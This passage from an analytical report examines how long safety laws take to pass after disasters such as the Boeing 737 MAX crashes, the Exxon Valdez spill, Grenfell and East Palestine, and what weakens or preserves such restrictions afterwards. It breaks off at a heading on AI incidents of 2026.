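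Nearly five years after the law passed, it had not ended the conflicts of interest it was meant to control. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some of them connected with the door plug. The violations included interfering with the independence of safety officials, according to *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. The FAA was willing to act on such interference, but the proposed fine is tiny for a company of Boeing's size.

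### A prosecution without a trial

The criminal case ended with less than the victims' families wanted. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and improved its compliance with anti-fraud laws. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and the company agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

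In May 2025, under President Trump, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea. The new deal required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion: a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for safety, quality and compliance. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge that November because he believed he had no power to refuse, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". An appeals court upheld the dismissal in March 2026 and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

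Thirty-one families had joined that appeal, seven years after the crashes. Boeing's lawyer told the court that more than 60 others supported the deal. Civil cases continued separately, and in 2026 juries awarded $49.5 million to the family of one passenger on the Ethiopian flight and $29 million to the family of another. By then Boeing had settled the great majority of claims without publishing the terms.

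The 2021 agreement was a kind of restriction because it set conditions on how Boeing ran its business. Prosecutors could enforce or replace it without asking Congress, and under a new administration they settled for less than the guilty plea their predecessors had obtained. Congress would have to pass another law to end the Act's controls on certification.

### Was the Act early or late?

The Act was still in force in March 2024, five years after the second crash, so it counts as a lasting restriction. Whether it became law before attention faded, as the hypothesis requires, depends on how one measures attention.

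The grounding kept the MAX in the news, and 39 per cent of Americans still said they were very or somewhat familiar with the crashes. If coverage had faded as fast as it did after other disasters, even Fukushima, it would have vanished long before the Act passed in December 2020. The Act would then count against the strict version of the hypothesis, as the Swiss ban on new reactors does. A monthly count of MAX coverage from 2018 to 2020 would be better evidence of how long the coverage lasted.

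The case more clearly supports a weaker claim, that a restriction can outlast alarm when ending it requires an official decision. Passengers could go back to the MAX only when the FAA allowed it, and their return did not repeal the controls on certification. The relaxed deadline of 2022 shows the limits of this protection, since the manufacturer still had a strong reason to seek a change after most voters had lost interest.

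The Act may also have lasted because the industry found it acceptable. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association, a trade body, largely supported the certification measures and said many of them advanced changes it had long wanted. Alarm over the crashes probably helped to pass the law, but keeping it in force required much less alarm because hardly anyone was trying to repeal it.

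## Must a law pass while public attention is high?

Most safety laws that follow a disaster pass after public attention has fallen. The aviation Act of 2020 took 21 months, which is not unusual after a famous disaster. Bills that politicians had already drafted tend to pass sooner. But a few laws have taken about five years or longer, and some bipartisan bills never pass.

### Twelve disasters and the laws that followed

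The table gives the number of complete months between each disaster and the main law that followed it.

| Disaster | Date | Main law | Months | Earlier bill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide birth defects | Drug withdrawn in West Germany, November 1961 | US Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 10 | Yes, from 1961 |
| Seveso chemical release, Italy | July 1976 | European directive on major accident hazards, June 1982 | 71 | No |
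| Bhopal gas leak, India | December 1984 | Environment (Protection) Act, May 1986 | 17 | None known |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 16 | Yes, from the 1970s |
| Sago mine explosion, West Virginia | January 2006 | MINER Act, June 2006 | 5 | No |
| Chatsworth train collision, California | September 2008 | Rail Safety Improvement Act, October 2008 | 1 | Yes, both chambers had passed versions |
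| Upper Big Branch mine explosion, West Virginia | April 2010 | None | – | Yes, the House had passed one in 2008 |
| *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill | April 2010 | RESTORE Act, July 2012, on how to spend the penalties | 26 | No |
| Fukushima (German response) | March 2011 | Atomic Energy Act amendment, July 2011 | 4 | Yes, an earlier phase-out law |
| Grenfell Tower fire, London | June 2017 | Building Safety Act, April 2022 | 58 | No |
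| Boeing 737 MAX, second crash | March 2019 | Aircraft certification Act, December 2020 | 21 | No |
| East Palestine derailment, Ohio | February 2023 | None by late November 2026 | 45 so far | No, though unions had sought parts of it |

The comparison is biased because it uses famous cases. People are more likely to remember a disaster that led to a law, so a wider sample would probably contain far more than two failures. Eight of the twelve cases also concern the US Congress, where 41 of the 100 senators can usually block a bill. Choosing the "main" law and when to start counting also takes judgement. The thalidomide law passed ten months after the drug's withdrawal in Germany, but less than three months after the newspaper story that alarmed Americans.

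With those limits in mind, the earlier bills seem to matter. In the five cases with one, the median wait for a law was 10 months, counting Upper Big Branch as a wait that never ended. In the other seven it was 26 months, whatever happens to the East Palestine bill. Part of the gap may come from politicians' existing interest in the subject rather than from having a text ready, since that interest is usually why a bill exists.

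All ten laws were late when measured against ordinary news coverage, even the one after Chatsworth. If the limit is instead the eleven months suggested by Gallup's British poll after Chernobyl, four passed in time and six were late.

### How the *Exxon Valdez* ended a deadlock

The tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, on 24 March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been trying since the mid-1970s to write a single law on who pays for a spill. State laws were the main obstacle. Several made spillers pay without limit. The House wanted federal law to override them and wanted the country to join international agreements that capped a shipowner's liability. The Senate would not accept this. In 1986 Congress created a clean-up fund but did not authorise anyone to spend it.

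The spill made a cap on liability very hard to defend. Its timing also helped the Senate's side of the argument, because George Mitchell of Maine, a leading opponent of overriding the states, had become majority leader that January and largely controlled which bills reached the floor.

Even so, the law took almost seventeen months. The Senate passed a bill in August 1989 and the House passed a different one in November, and negotiators argued over the differences until the following summer. The final Act left the state laws alone and kept the United States out of the international agreements. It opened the clean-up fund, raised the federal limits on liability and required single-hull tankers to be phased out over 25 years. It also kept the *Exxon Valdez* out of Prince William Sound by excluding any ship that had recently spilled more than a million gallons. Both chambers passed the final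 text with no votes against it.

Other accidents helped the bill pass. Three ships spilled oil in American waters within about a day in June 1989, a tanker fouled beaches in southern California in February 1990, and another caught fire off Texas that June. The outrage over the Alaska spill, which Birkland emphasises, surely started the process, but members of Congress had new spills to worry about while they finished the bill.

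This makes it hard to tell whether the Act fits the hypothesis that lasting restrictions must come early. It was still in force five years after the spill. The law was probably late, and therefore a counterexample, if only attention to the *Exxon Valdez* counts, but it may well have been on time if attention to oil spills in general counts.

### Why the East Palestine bill stalled

On 3 February 2023 a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas, derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated. DC Journal reports that a trackside detector alerted the crew, who braked, but the 23rd car left the rails before the train could stop. Officials then burned the contents of five tank cars because they feared an explosion, and a mushroom cloud rose over the town. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the burn had been unnecessary.

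Ohio's senators, Democrat Sherrod Brown and Republican J.D. Vance, introduced a rail-safety bill in March 2023. By December, the *Railway Safety Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) had six Democratic and six Republican sponsors. It covered heat detectors, inspections, hazardous cargo and fines, and required at least two crew members on a train. President Biden and former President Trump both supported rail-safety legislation. Fortune (2023) reported that legislatures in at least a dozen states had advanced their own measures, although it was unclear whether they had the authority to regulate railways in this way.

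The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 16 to 11 on 10 May, three months after the derailment. But according to The Hill's *Railway reform bill clears Senate Commerce Committee in bipartisan vote* (2023), only two Republicans on the committee, Vance and Eric Schmitt, voted for it, and it needed 60 votes on the Senate floor. A year after the accident, its sponsors were confident they would find those votes, but NOTUS's *Why the Rail Safety Push Stalled Out in Congress* (2024) reported that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had not committed to a vote.

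Counts of the bill's supporters differ slightly. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who had chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter that only seven Republicans had publicly supported it, which left it two votes short (Senate Commerce Committee, *During Week of East Palestine Derailment Anniversary, Cantwell Urges Commerce Chair*, 2025). The sponsors may have also counted senators who would have voted yes but preferred not to announce it. This can't be confirmed because the vote never happened.

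Having sponsors from both parties may even have hurt the bill by 2024. Lee (2024), in *Rail safety bill likely doomed despite high-profile backing*, pointed out that Schumer might not want to give a victory to Vance, by then the Republican candidate for vice president. Republican leaders might not want to help Brown and his fellow sponsor Bob Casey, who both faced difficult re-election races.

The railways also had substantive arguments against the bill. John Thune, then the second most senior Senate Republican and a former rail lobbyist, saw value in the detectors and the emergency measures, but said that otherwise "there's not much in the proposed legislation that would address the root cause". The two-person crew rule had the weakest connection to the accident. The MAHA Report's *Rail Safety Bill Clears Key Hurdle* (2026), a campaign newsletter that favours the bill, quotes an opponent's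 objection that three people were in the cab at East Palestine. Unions had been demanding the rule since before the derailment, and railways could argue that it was a labour issue rather than a safety measure.

Supporters could answer that several other provisions followed the NTSB's recommendations closely. The 2026 version requires a heat detector every 15 miles on average, compared with 25 at present. *After East Palestine crash, a rail safety win but health questions remain* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) gives both sides of the argument over whether the railways still need new rules. The industry's trade association called 2025 the safest year in its history on several measures. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, replied that employee deaths and the rate of derailments had stayed flat. Norfolk Southern had by then changed its practices without the law, completing four of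 the five recommendations the board made to it.

The bill had a second chance in May 2026, when a House committee was preparing a five-year transport bill worth about $580 billion and Trump urged it to include the rail measures. The Spokesman-Review's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* reports that members added them by 54 votes to 11, although the chairman, Sam Graves, objected that they would cost Americans "billions". The committee then passed the whole package by 62 to 2.

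The House never voted on the 2026 highway bill. In September, Congress extended the existing transport law until 11 December, and by late November it was expected to extend the law again. According to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026), it was unclear whether the Congress that meets in January 2027 would work from the 2026 bill or start afresh.

The railways lobbied throughout, and the delay also helped them. The derailment had faded from national news long before the 2024 election, and by 2025 two of the bill's main sponsors had lost their seats and a third had become vice president.

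### What shocks do to bills and laws

Studies that cover many events are more useful here than single cases like these, which can support almost any theory. According to the research summary in Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, Birkland found that more news coverage and more damage generally brought more attention to the problems a disaster revealed. His later work found that governments do learn from disasters, but rarely, and usually only under certain conditions.

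A congressional committee can call a hearing within days without anyone else's agreement, whereas a law needs the approval of both chambers and the president. A count of hearings is therefore closer to a measure of news coverage than of policy.

The most careful evidence on bills and laws comes from gun policy. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin (2020) studied a quarter-century of firearm legislation in the American states, comparing what happened after mass shootings with what would otherwise be expected. They found that a mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced in the state by about 15 per cent over the following year, a large response given that mass shootings account for a small share of gun deaths.

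Shootings led to more gun bills in general, but they changed the law mainly by loosening restrictions. Where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. Where Democrats did, the researchers found no significant effect on enacted laws.

Some of this should also apply to technology. Introducing a bill takes a legislator very little effort, so a rise in bills after an accident is weak evidence that any will pass. What passes also depends on who holds power when the accident happens, as it did in Germany and Taiwan after Fukushima.

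The loosening of gun laws after shootings probably applies less well to technology disasters. Millions of gun owners care about their rights and respond to a shooting by defending them, but few voters feel that way about tank cars or cockpit software. Companies do, but after an accident they usually try to stop or soften new rules, because asking to weaken existing ones would look bad. Poliquin suggested another factor that could matter more over time. He told UCLA Anderson Review that gun-control groups were now better organised, so well-informed advocates would be ready to promote specific policies after each new shooting. The same would apply to a group that campaigns on rail or building safety.

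### How late bills still pass

A bill that doesn't pass while public attention is high can still pass after another disaster, though that means waiting for the kind of event the law is meant to prevent. Later spills helped the *Exxon Valdez* law, and the Senate passed the mine-safety bill that followed Sago within days of an explosion that killed five more miners in Kentucky in May 2006. Europe's Seveso directive took almost six years, partly because member states had to agree on it, and governments tightened it after Bhopal and after a 1986 warehouse fire in Switzerland that poisoned the Rhine.

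Official inquiries can keep attention on a subject without another disaster. The Grenfell Tower fire of 14 June 2017 killed 72 people in a London block of flats whose new cladding was combustible. Six people had died in a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London block, and in 2013 the coroner asked ministers to review the fire-safety guidance. They had not finished the review when Grenfell burned.

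After Grenfell the government set up a public inquiry and a separate review of building regulations by the engineer Judith Hackitt. Her final report, in May 2018, did not recommend a ban on combustible cladding, but survivors and many MPs demanded one, and ministers banned it on new tall residential buildings from December 2018. The larger reform, a new regulator for high-rise buildings and legal duties on the people who own and manage them, came later, in the Building Safety Act of April 2022. The inquiry's final report was published in September 2024.

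Grenfell stayed in the news partly because its consequences kept reaching new people. Inspectors found dangerous cladding on hundreds of other buildings, and flat owners with no connection to the fire faced enormous repair bills or could not sell. The grounding of the 737 MAX similarly kept its crashes in the news. The cladding ban is fairly good evidence against the strict hypothesis, because ministers imposed it eighteen months after the fire and it was still in force at the five-year mark. Defending the hypothesis would require arguing that attention to Grenfell had never fallen near its baseline, which is possible in Britain.

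Inquiry reports are not always useful. Birkland has called many "lessons learned" reports "fantasy documents" because officials write them in a hurry and for political reasons, and the reports show little sign that anyone has learned anything. The Grenfell inquiry, however, took seven years, so it was not rushed.

Congress can pass a measure without public interest by attaching it to a must-pass bill. The 2020 aviation Act passed inside a spending bill, and the law on *Deepwater Horizon* penalties inside a transport bill. The rail-safety measures show how this approach can fail. In *Deluzio Statement on Advancing His ‘Railway Safety Act’ Through Must-Pass Transportation Bill* (2026), the office of Rep. Chris Deluzio called the House committee's vote the most momentum rail safety had seen in years. But Congress only had to fund roads, and it could do that by extending the old law. In July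 2026 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked senators to attach the rail measures to an extension if necessary. Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican who chairs one of the Senate committees concerned, said she was leaning against it, according to Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*.

A change of majority can revive a bill or defeat it. In the elections of November 2026 the Democrats gained 47 seats in the House and nine in the Senate. Rick Larsen, who is expected to take over the House transport committee, was not among the eleven members who voted against the rail measures, and Graves is retiring. This improves the bill's chances, though Troy Nehls, the Republican who proposed the amendment, is also leaving. After the Upper Big Branch explosion, which killed 29 miners, a mine-safety bill won a majority in the House in December 2010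 but failed because the procedure used required two-thirds. Republicans took control of the House the next month, and the bill never became law.

Pressure from organised victims seems to work most steadily, though slowly. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB had recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry equipment that shows pilots the traffic around them. The Senate voted unanimously to require it in December 2025, but the bill later failed in the House by a single vote after the Pentagon withdrew its support. The victims' families kept campaigning. In November 2026, almost two years after the crash, Senator Ted Cruz stood with them to announce an agreement in principle between the two chambers (CBS News, *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*, 2026). The bill had still not become law,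 and Cruz said negotiators had a few points left to settle.

Victims do not always want what the bill offers. Misti Allison, who lives a mile from the East Palestine derailment, testified to Congress in 2023 and was still pressing for the rail bill three years later. But she and another campaigner, Jami Wallace, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that many residents cared more about their health than the bill. Wallace said she had counted more than 60 friends and neighbours with cancer. Nobody has shown that the derailment caused those cancers, and a law about heat detectors would not help people who are already ill.

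### The case against hasty law

If laws can still pass after public attention fades, legislators have less reason to hurry. Hurrying also has risks, because a law written in the weeks after a disaster may target whatever frightened people most, or whatever its sponsors already wanted. Critics have made both complaints about the American response to thalidomide.

From the late 1950s, doctors in West Germany and many other countries gave pregnant women thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence that it was safe. The manufacturer had still given tablets to more than a thousand American doctors in what it called a trial, and many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

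Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mostly because of its prices. He introduced a bill in 1961, and by June 1962 opponents had removed much of it. In July *The Washington Post* told the story of Kelsey and thalidomide, and the bill regained support. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The parts on prices were largely gone, and the main new requirement was that manufacturers prove a drug works before selling it.

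Thalidomide was an odd reason for Congress to require proof in 1962 that drugs work, because it was an effective sedative. The problem was its safety, and American law had since 1938 required manufacturers to show that drugs were safe, which is how Kelsey was able to hold it up. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new requirement had harmed patients. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half since 1962, and he estimated that patients had lost more from the missing drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones.

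Peltzman's argument has two weak points. New drugs were already becoming less common before the Act passed, so he may have blamed it for a decline that had other causes. And when the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had approved before 1962, it found that more than 1,000 were not effective for their claimed uses. Losing drugs like those does patients very little harm. The Act also directly addressed a problem thalidomide had exposed by requiring companies to report on their trials and, in most cases, obtain patients' consent.

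It is also doubtful that the 1962 law was hasty. Congress passed it less than three months after the newspaper story, but had already held hearings on the industry for more than two years. The proof-of-effectiveness rule was already in Kefauver's bill, so people had time to debate it. Critics would have a stronger case against the Sago mine law, which was drafted and passed in under six months with no earlier version.

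Waiting does not reliably improve a bill either. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act* (2026), Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who now co-sponsors the rail-safety bill, says its drafters learned in the three years since the East Palestine derailment to consult the industry, emergency services and local communities. He calls the new version balanced and "data-driven". But the 2026 bill still requires a crew of two, the provision least connected to the accident. Graves singled out that provision when he voted against the measures in May.

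## What weakens or preserves a restriction after attention has gone?

After a safety law passes, an agency still has to write detailed rules, Congress has to fund staff, and companies have to meet deadlines. Inspectors then decide which lapses to punish and which exceptions to allow. Newspapers rarely cover these steps, but the regulated companies track them all.

A restriction can therefore be in force but have little effect. In June 2024 a US rule took effect that required offshore oil companies to set aside more money for dismantling old wells and platforms. According to Mondaq's *BOEM Proposed Rule Includes Significant Changes To 2024 Financial Assurance Regulations*, the government never fully implemented it. After a new president took office in January 2025, the Interior Department, which manages oil drilling in federal waters, announced in May that it would rewrite the rule. The department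 expects the version it proposed in March 2026 to save companies about $484 million a year.

### Which reforms last

The American political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), asked why some highly praised reforms last while others erode. His six cases include airline deregulation, tax reform, farm subsidies and government purchasing. Kelman, who led the purchasing reforms in the 1990s, describes these reforms in *How to sustain reforms* (2008) as the hardest kind to achieve, because they serve the general public and have no powerful interest group behind them.

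Patashnik argues that lasting reforms destroy the old "policy subsystem", the officials, legislators and interest groups that ran that area of policy, and so change who would gain from going back. In 1978 Congress began to remove federal controls on air fares and routes, and at the end of 1984 it closed the agency that had run them. Airlines meanwhile spent heavily on new networks built around hub airports. Restoring the old system would have meant recreating the agency and wasting much of that investment. The tax reform of 1986 had no such protection. It abolished many tax breaks, but the congressional committees that write tax law kept the power to grant new ones, and they did so over the following years.

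Voters can acquire a stake in a reform too. In a later article, Patashnik and Zelizer write that President Johnson was confident older Americans would mobilise to protect Medicare, their public health insurance, once they had it. They did, but when Congress extended Medicare in 1988 to cover catastrophic illness and charged better-off pensioners for it, the pensioners protested and Congress repealed the extension the next year.

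Kamarck, who ran an overhaul of the federal government in the 1990s, writes in *Reinventing Reform* that reform is almost always unpopular in the short term. Safety rules that follow a disaster, unlike most reforms, are popular at first, but they are harder to defend later. Pensioners can see that Medicare pays their bills, but nobody knows which crash a safety rule has prevented, so few voters will defend it. If Patashnik is right, other people need a reason to want the rule kept, such as the regulator's staff, victims' families or companies that have already paid to comply.

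His argument also suggests that a company has less reason to campaign against a rule once it has bought the safety equipment the rule requires, because repeal wouldn't get its money back. If the rule requires monthly tests and reports, repeal would still save the company money.

### Automatic train control after Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train. The engineer had been sending text messages. The collision killed 25 people and injured 135, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2015). The National Transportation Safety Board had been calling since 1970 for equipment to stop trains automatically.

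The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law five weeks after the collision. It gave railways until 31 December 2015 to install "positive train control" on lines that carried passengers or chemicals poisonous to inhale. The Act required a system that could stop a train before a collision or derailment, but did not specify the technology. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *FACT SHEET*, the job covered more than 20,000 locomotives and 60,000 miles of track.

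Railways raised concerns about the deadline, but the first attempts to change it failed. Congress left the subject out of its July 2012 transport law. Over the next two years, it also failed to pass one bill to extend the deadline and another to help pay for the equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2015). While the deadline was still years away, the mandate stayed in place unless Congress acted.

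By 2015 the approaching deadline helped the railways instead. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, found that most railways did not expect to meet it. The trade magazine ISHN reported that freight companies had spent about $6 billion but none would finish in time, and that freight and commuter lines warned they might have to stop running trains. Missing the deadline would also have meant heavy fines (Fortune, 2015).

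In May 2015 an Amtrak train derailed at high speed in Philadelphia, killing eight people, and the NTSB said that positive train control would have prevented the accident. Even so, both chambers of Congress voted overwhelmingly in October to move the deadline for installing it to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railways that met certain conditions. The change was part of a short-term extension of highway funding. Congress can attach a delay to a must-pass bill as easily as a safety measure, and it did so again in 2022 to relax the deadline for cockpit alerts on the 737 MAX.

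Feinstein (2015), one of the senators who had written the 2008 law, called the extension "unfortunate" in a speech, *Positive Train Control*. By July 2018 every railway seemed likely to ask for the extra time, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline and more than twelve years after the collision, the Federal Railroad Administration announced that the system was working on all the lines that needed it.

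The railways had lobbied for more time, and Congress never dropped the requirement itself. Patashnik's theory would explain this by the billions the railways had already spent. But asking for repeal a few months after the Philadelphia derailment would also have been hard, so the money may not have been decisive.

The terms of the extension probably also helped. The Transportation Department's *Background*, an official summary, explains that the extra two years covered only certain operational work, not hardware. A railway therefore had to buy and install the equipment before it could qualify for more time, and once it had done so, repeal would have saved it much less.

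### The drilling moratorium and the regulator

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and caused the largest offshore oil spill in US history. The Interior Department stopped most deepwater drilling on 28 May, but a federal judge lifted the moratorium on 22 June. On 12 July the department issued a new one, set to expire by the end of November. According to the department's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling* (2010), the new order drew on further evidence of the risks and restricted drilling by type of equipment rather than by depth.

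Ken Salazar, the interior secretary, ended the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early and about three weeks after engineers permanently sealed the well. Before drilling again, a company had to show that it could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout, and its chief executive had to certify that it had complied with all the rules, according to the Interior Department's press release *Salazar* (2010).

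Some of the strongest pressure to end the moratorium came from Louisiana, which had suffered badly from the spill but depended on the industry for jobs. Mary Landrieu, a Democratic senator for the state, blocked the appointment of the president's budget director in protest. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts moratorium on deep-water drilling in Gulf of Mexico* (2010) also reports that the department issued 12 permits for shallow-water drilling in the six months after the blowout, compared with about 12 a month before it. The moratorium did not cover shallow water, but officials still cut new permits there by more than 80 per cent, presumably because they were checking applications against new requirements.

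Congress passed no law on drilling safety. Two years after the explosion, Oil Spill Commission Action (2012), a group set up by members of the presidential commission on the spill to track its recommendations, criticized Congress for enacting no legislation in response. The group gave Congress a D and the administration a B, according to Scientific American's *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts*. The new safety measures therefore rested on Interior Department decisions, which a later secretary could change.

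One of those decisions, which Salazar ordered in May 2010, was to break up the department's own regulator, the Minerals Management Service. It had leased the seabed, collected the revenue and enforced safety, so it had a financial interest in the drilling it was supposed to police. By late 2011, a leasing bureau, a separate Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) and an independent revenue office had replaced it.

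On 10 July 2026 one of his successors, Doug Burgum, signed an order that merged the two bureaus again. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* gives his reasons. The department said that investigators had blamed the disaster mainly on companies' operational failures, and that having two sets of managers and computer systems was wasteful. It also said that the revenue office would remain separate and that the safety rules adopted since the spill were still in force.

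Critics of the merger dispute the first point. Environmental groups recalled that the old regulator had been too close to the industry, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Stevenson (2026) reports in *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* that former investigators also warned that the merger could harm safety. The presidential commission had criticised both the industry and the government.

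The leasing and safety bureaus had been separate for about fifteen years, which is long for an arrangement that one official could reverse. But few of the arrangement's defenders stood to lose anything if it ended. The bureaus already had offices in the same cities, and no oil company investment depended on keeping them apart.

### The well-control rule

BSEE published its main rule on preventing blowouts in April 2016, six years after the Deepwater Horizon explosion. A blowout preventer is a stack of valves on top of a well that can seal it if oil and gas surge upwards, and the one on that rig's well had failed. The rule brought together and tightened the requirements for blowout preventers and well design, and it required independent inspectors to check the equipment.

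Companies could ask BSEE for permission to comply with its well safety rules in some other way. The Maritime Executive's *BSEE Issued Hundreds of Waivers for Well Safety Rules* (2019) reports that the agency granted about 1,700 of these waivers between August 2016 and March 2018. A third of them concerned tests of blowout preventers.

The two parties drew opposite conclusions from the waivers. In *Democrats grill offshore drilling safety agency on permit waivers*, a Politico article that the House Natural Resources Committee Democrats republished, one Democrat compared the rule to Swiss cheese, while a Republican thought the waivers proved it was unrealistic. A BSEE official said companies had to show that their alternative was at least as good as the agency's standard, but outsiders could not check this because BSEE had not released the detailed records.

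BSEE said it had approved nearly 700 waivers in the last six months of the Obama administration, which wrote the rule, and 960 in the first fourteen months of the Trump administration, which wanted to relax it. The monthly rate fell from about 115 to about 70. Companies may have needed more exceptions when the rule was new, but political hostility alone can't explain the waivers.

The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* gives the dates of the later changes. President Trump ordered a review in April 2017, and BSEE published a weaker version in May 2019. Environmental groups sued the next month, arguing that the agency had ignored the evidence behind the original rule. BSEE tightened some requirements again in August 2023, under President Biden, and proposed relaxing a few in February 2026, under President Trump.

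These revisions changed less than the politics around them might suggest. In its proposal in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal, BSEE says that the 2019 version left most of the 2016 rule unchanged. The latest proposed changes are smaller still. Companies would have 120 days instead of 90 to start investigating a blowout preventer failure, and would keep inspectors' qualifications on file instead of sending them to BSEE. The whole industry would save about $434,000 over ten years, while the changes BSEE proposed in 2018 would have saved an estimated $100 million a year.

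Patashnik's theory would attribute this to the money companies had spent on equipment and procedures in the meantime. Another possible explanation is that the 2019 revision removed most of what the industry objected to and the 2023 rule restored little of it. The administration is still interested in cutting offshore costs, since its new rule on dismantling platforms would save companies about 11,000 times as much each year. In August 2026 it also tried for a second time to ease the safety requirements for Arctic drilling (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

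### What it takes to end a restriction

The legal form of a restriction determines who has to act to end it. The table lists seven forms, roughly from easiest to hardest to end.

| Form | What ends it | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | A decision by the company | Norfolk Southern's safety changes after East Palestine | The company completed four of the NTSB's five recommendations |
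| Executive moratorium | A minister or a judge | Deepwater drilling, 2010 | Lifted within five months |
| Statute with an expiry date | Nothing, unless legislators renew it | US ban on new offshore leasing, from 1981 | Renewed every year until 2008 |
| Agency rule | A new rule, after public comment and perhaps a lawsuit | Well-control rule, 2016 | Revised twice, mostly intact |
| Statute | A vote of the legislature | Automatic train control, 2008 | Deadline extended, then met |
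| Referendum | Legally varies, politically often another vote | Italy's nuclear vote, 1987 | Parliament passed a new nuclear law in 2026 |
| Physical closure | Years of repair or building | Italy's reactors, closed by 1990 | None has run since |

Restrictions backed by law or physical closure do not always outlast weaker ones. INPO, the inspection body that American nuclear utilities set up for themselves, has outlived Belgium's nuclear phase-out law. Italians approved three repeals in 1987, and the one on Enel's foreign projects had lost its effect by 2004. Physical closure may not be final either, since the owner of Unit 1 at Three Mile Island plans to restart it.

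The ban on offshore leasing lasted more than 25 years, even though Congress had to renew it every year in the Interior Department's spending bill. Its supporters gave up in 2008, after petrol prices had reached a record. But new leasing off California did not follow, because successive administrations left the Pacific out of their final leasing plans. The Los Angeles Times article *Offshore oil rigs could be 'toppled' off California under Trump plan* (2026) describes the current attempt to reopen Pacific waters to leasing as the first in more than 40 years. Strong opposition in the coastal states probably did more to prevent leasing in that period than the wording of any law.

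Agency rules are hard to end because the agency has to publish a proposal, consider the public's comments and give reasons that will stand up in court. For the well-control rule, this took just over two years from the president's order. Some attempts run out of time. In October 2020, the first Trump administration proposed changing the rules on paying to dismantle platforms, but it left office before finishing, and the next administration wrote a stricter rule.

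Officials can weaken any restriction, whether it comes from a statute or an agency, by granting waivers, cutting inspectors or never finishing the detailed rules. Ranking restrictions by legal form also doesn't show whether a statute lasts because it is a statute or because it faced weak opposition, which often lets statutes pass.

### Early restrictions that failed and late ones that lasted

Downs claims that what governments build at the peak of public attention persists. Early restrictions that collapsed are evidence against that claim, but they do not contradict the hypothesis that lasting restrictions must come early. The deepwater moratorium is a poor example because it was always temporary. The break-up of the offshore regulator is a better one, although the separation lasted well over five years. Among the disasters from Three Mile Island to East Palestine, it is hard to find a safety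 statute that a legislature passed within months and repealed within five years. More often, as with train control, legislators kept the law but postponed its deadline.

Restrictions that came late and lasted are the main problem for the hypothesis. The American emergency-planning rule, the British cladding ban and the aviation Act all came after the eleven-month limit that British polls after Chernobyl suggest, although attention to Grenfell and the 737 MAX may have stayed high for longer. Prolonged attention is a much less plausible explanation for the well-control rule and the Swiss ban on new reactors, which each came about six years after the accident.

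The strict test excludes both of those restrictions because neither existed five years after the disaster. Counting five years from adoption would make more sense. Both restrictions would then pass, and both are evidence against the hypothesis. The strict test also overrates the train-control law. In September 2013, five years after Chatsworth, the mandate was in force, but no train yet had to carry the equipment.

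The claim that officials must start early, even if they finish late, matches the cases better. It fits the emergency-planning rule and the Swiss ban, and it fits the well-control rule because the Interior Department issued a first set of drilling-safety rules within six months of the explosion. But failed measures often start early too, as the rail-safety bill did. The offshore leasing ban does not fit this version well either. The 1969 oil spill at Santa Barbara turned many Californians against drilling, but Congress did not adopt the ban until twelve years later.

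The difference may be whether a restriction needed a legislative majority after the public had moved on. American regulators wrote the emergency-planning and well-control rules, and British ministers imposed the cladding ban, under powers they already had. The sponsors of the rail bill still need a majority.

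## What happened to alarm and legislation after the AI incidents of 2026?

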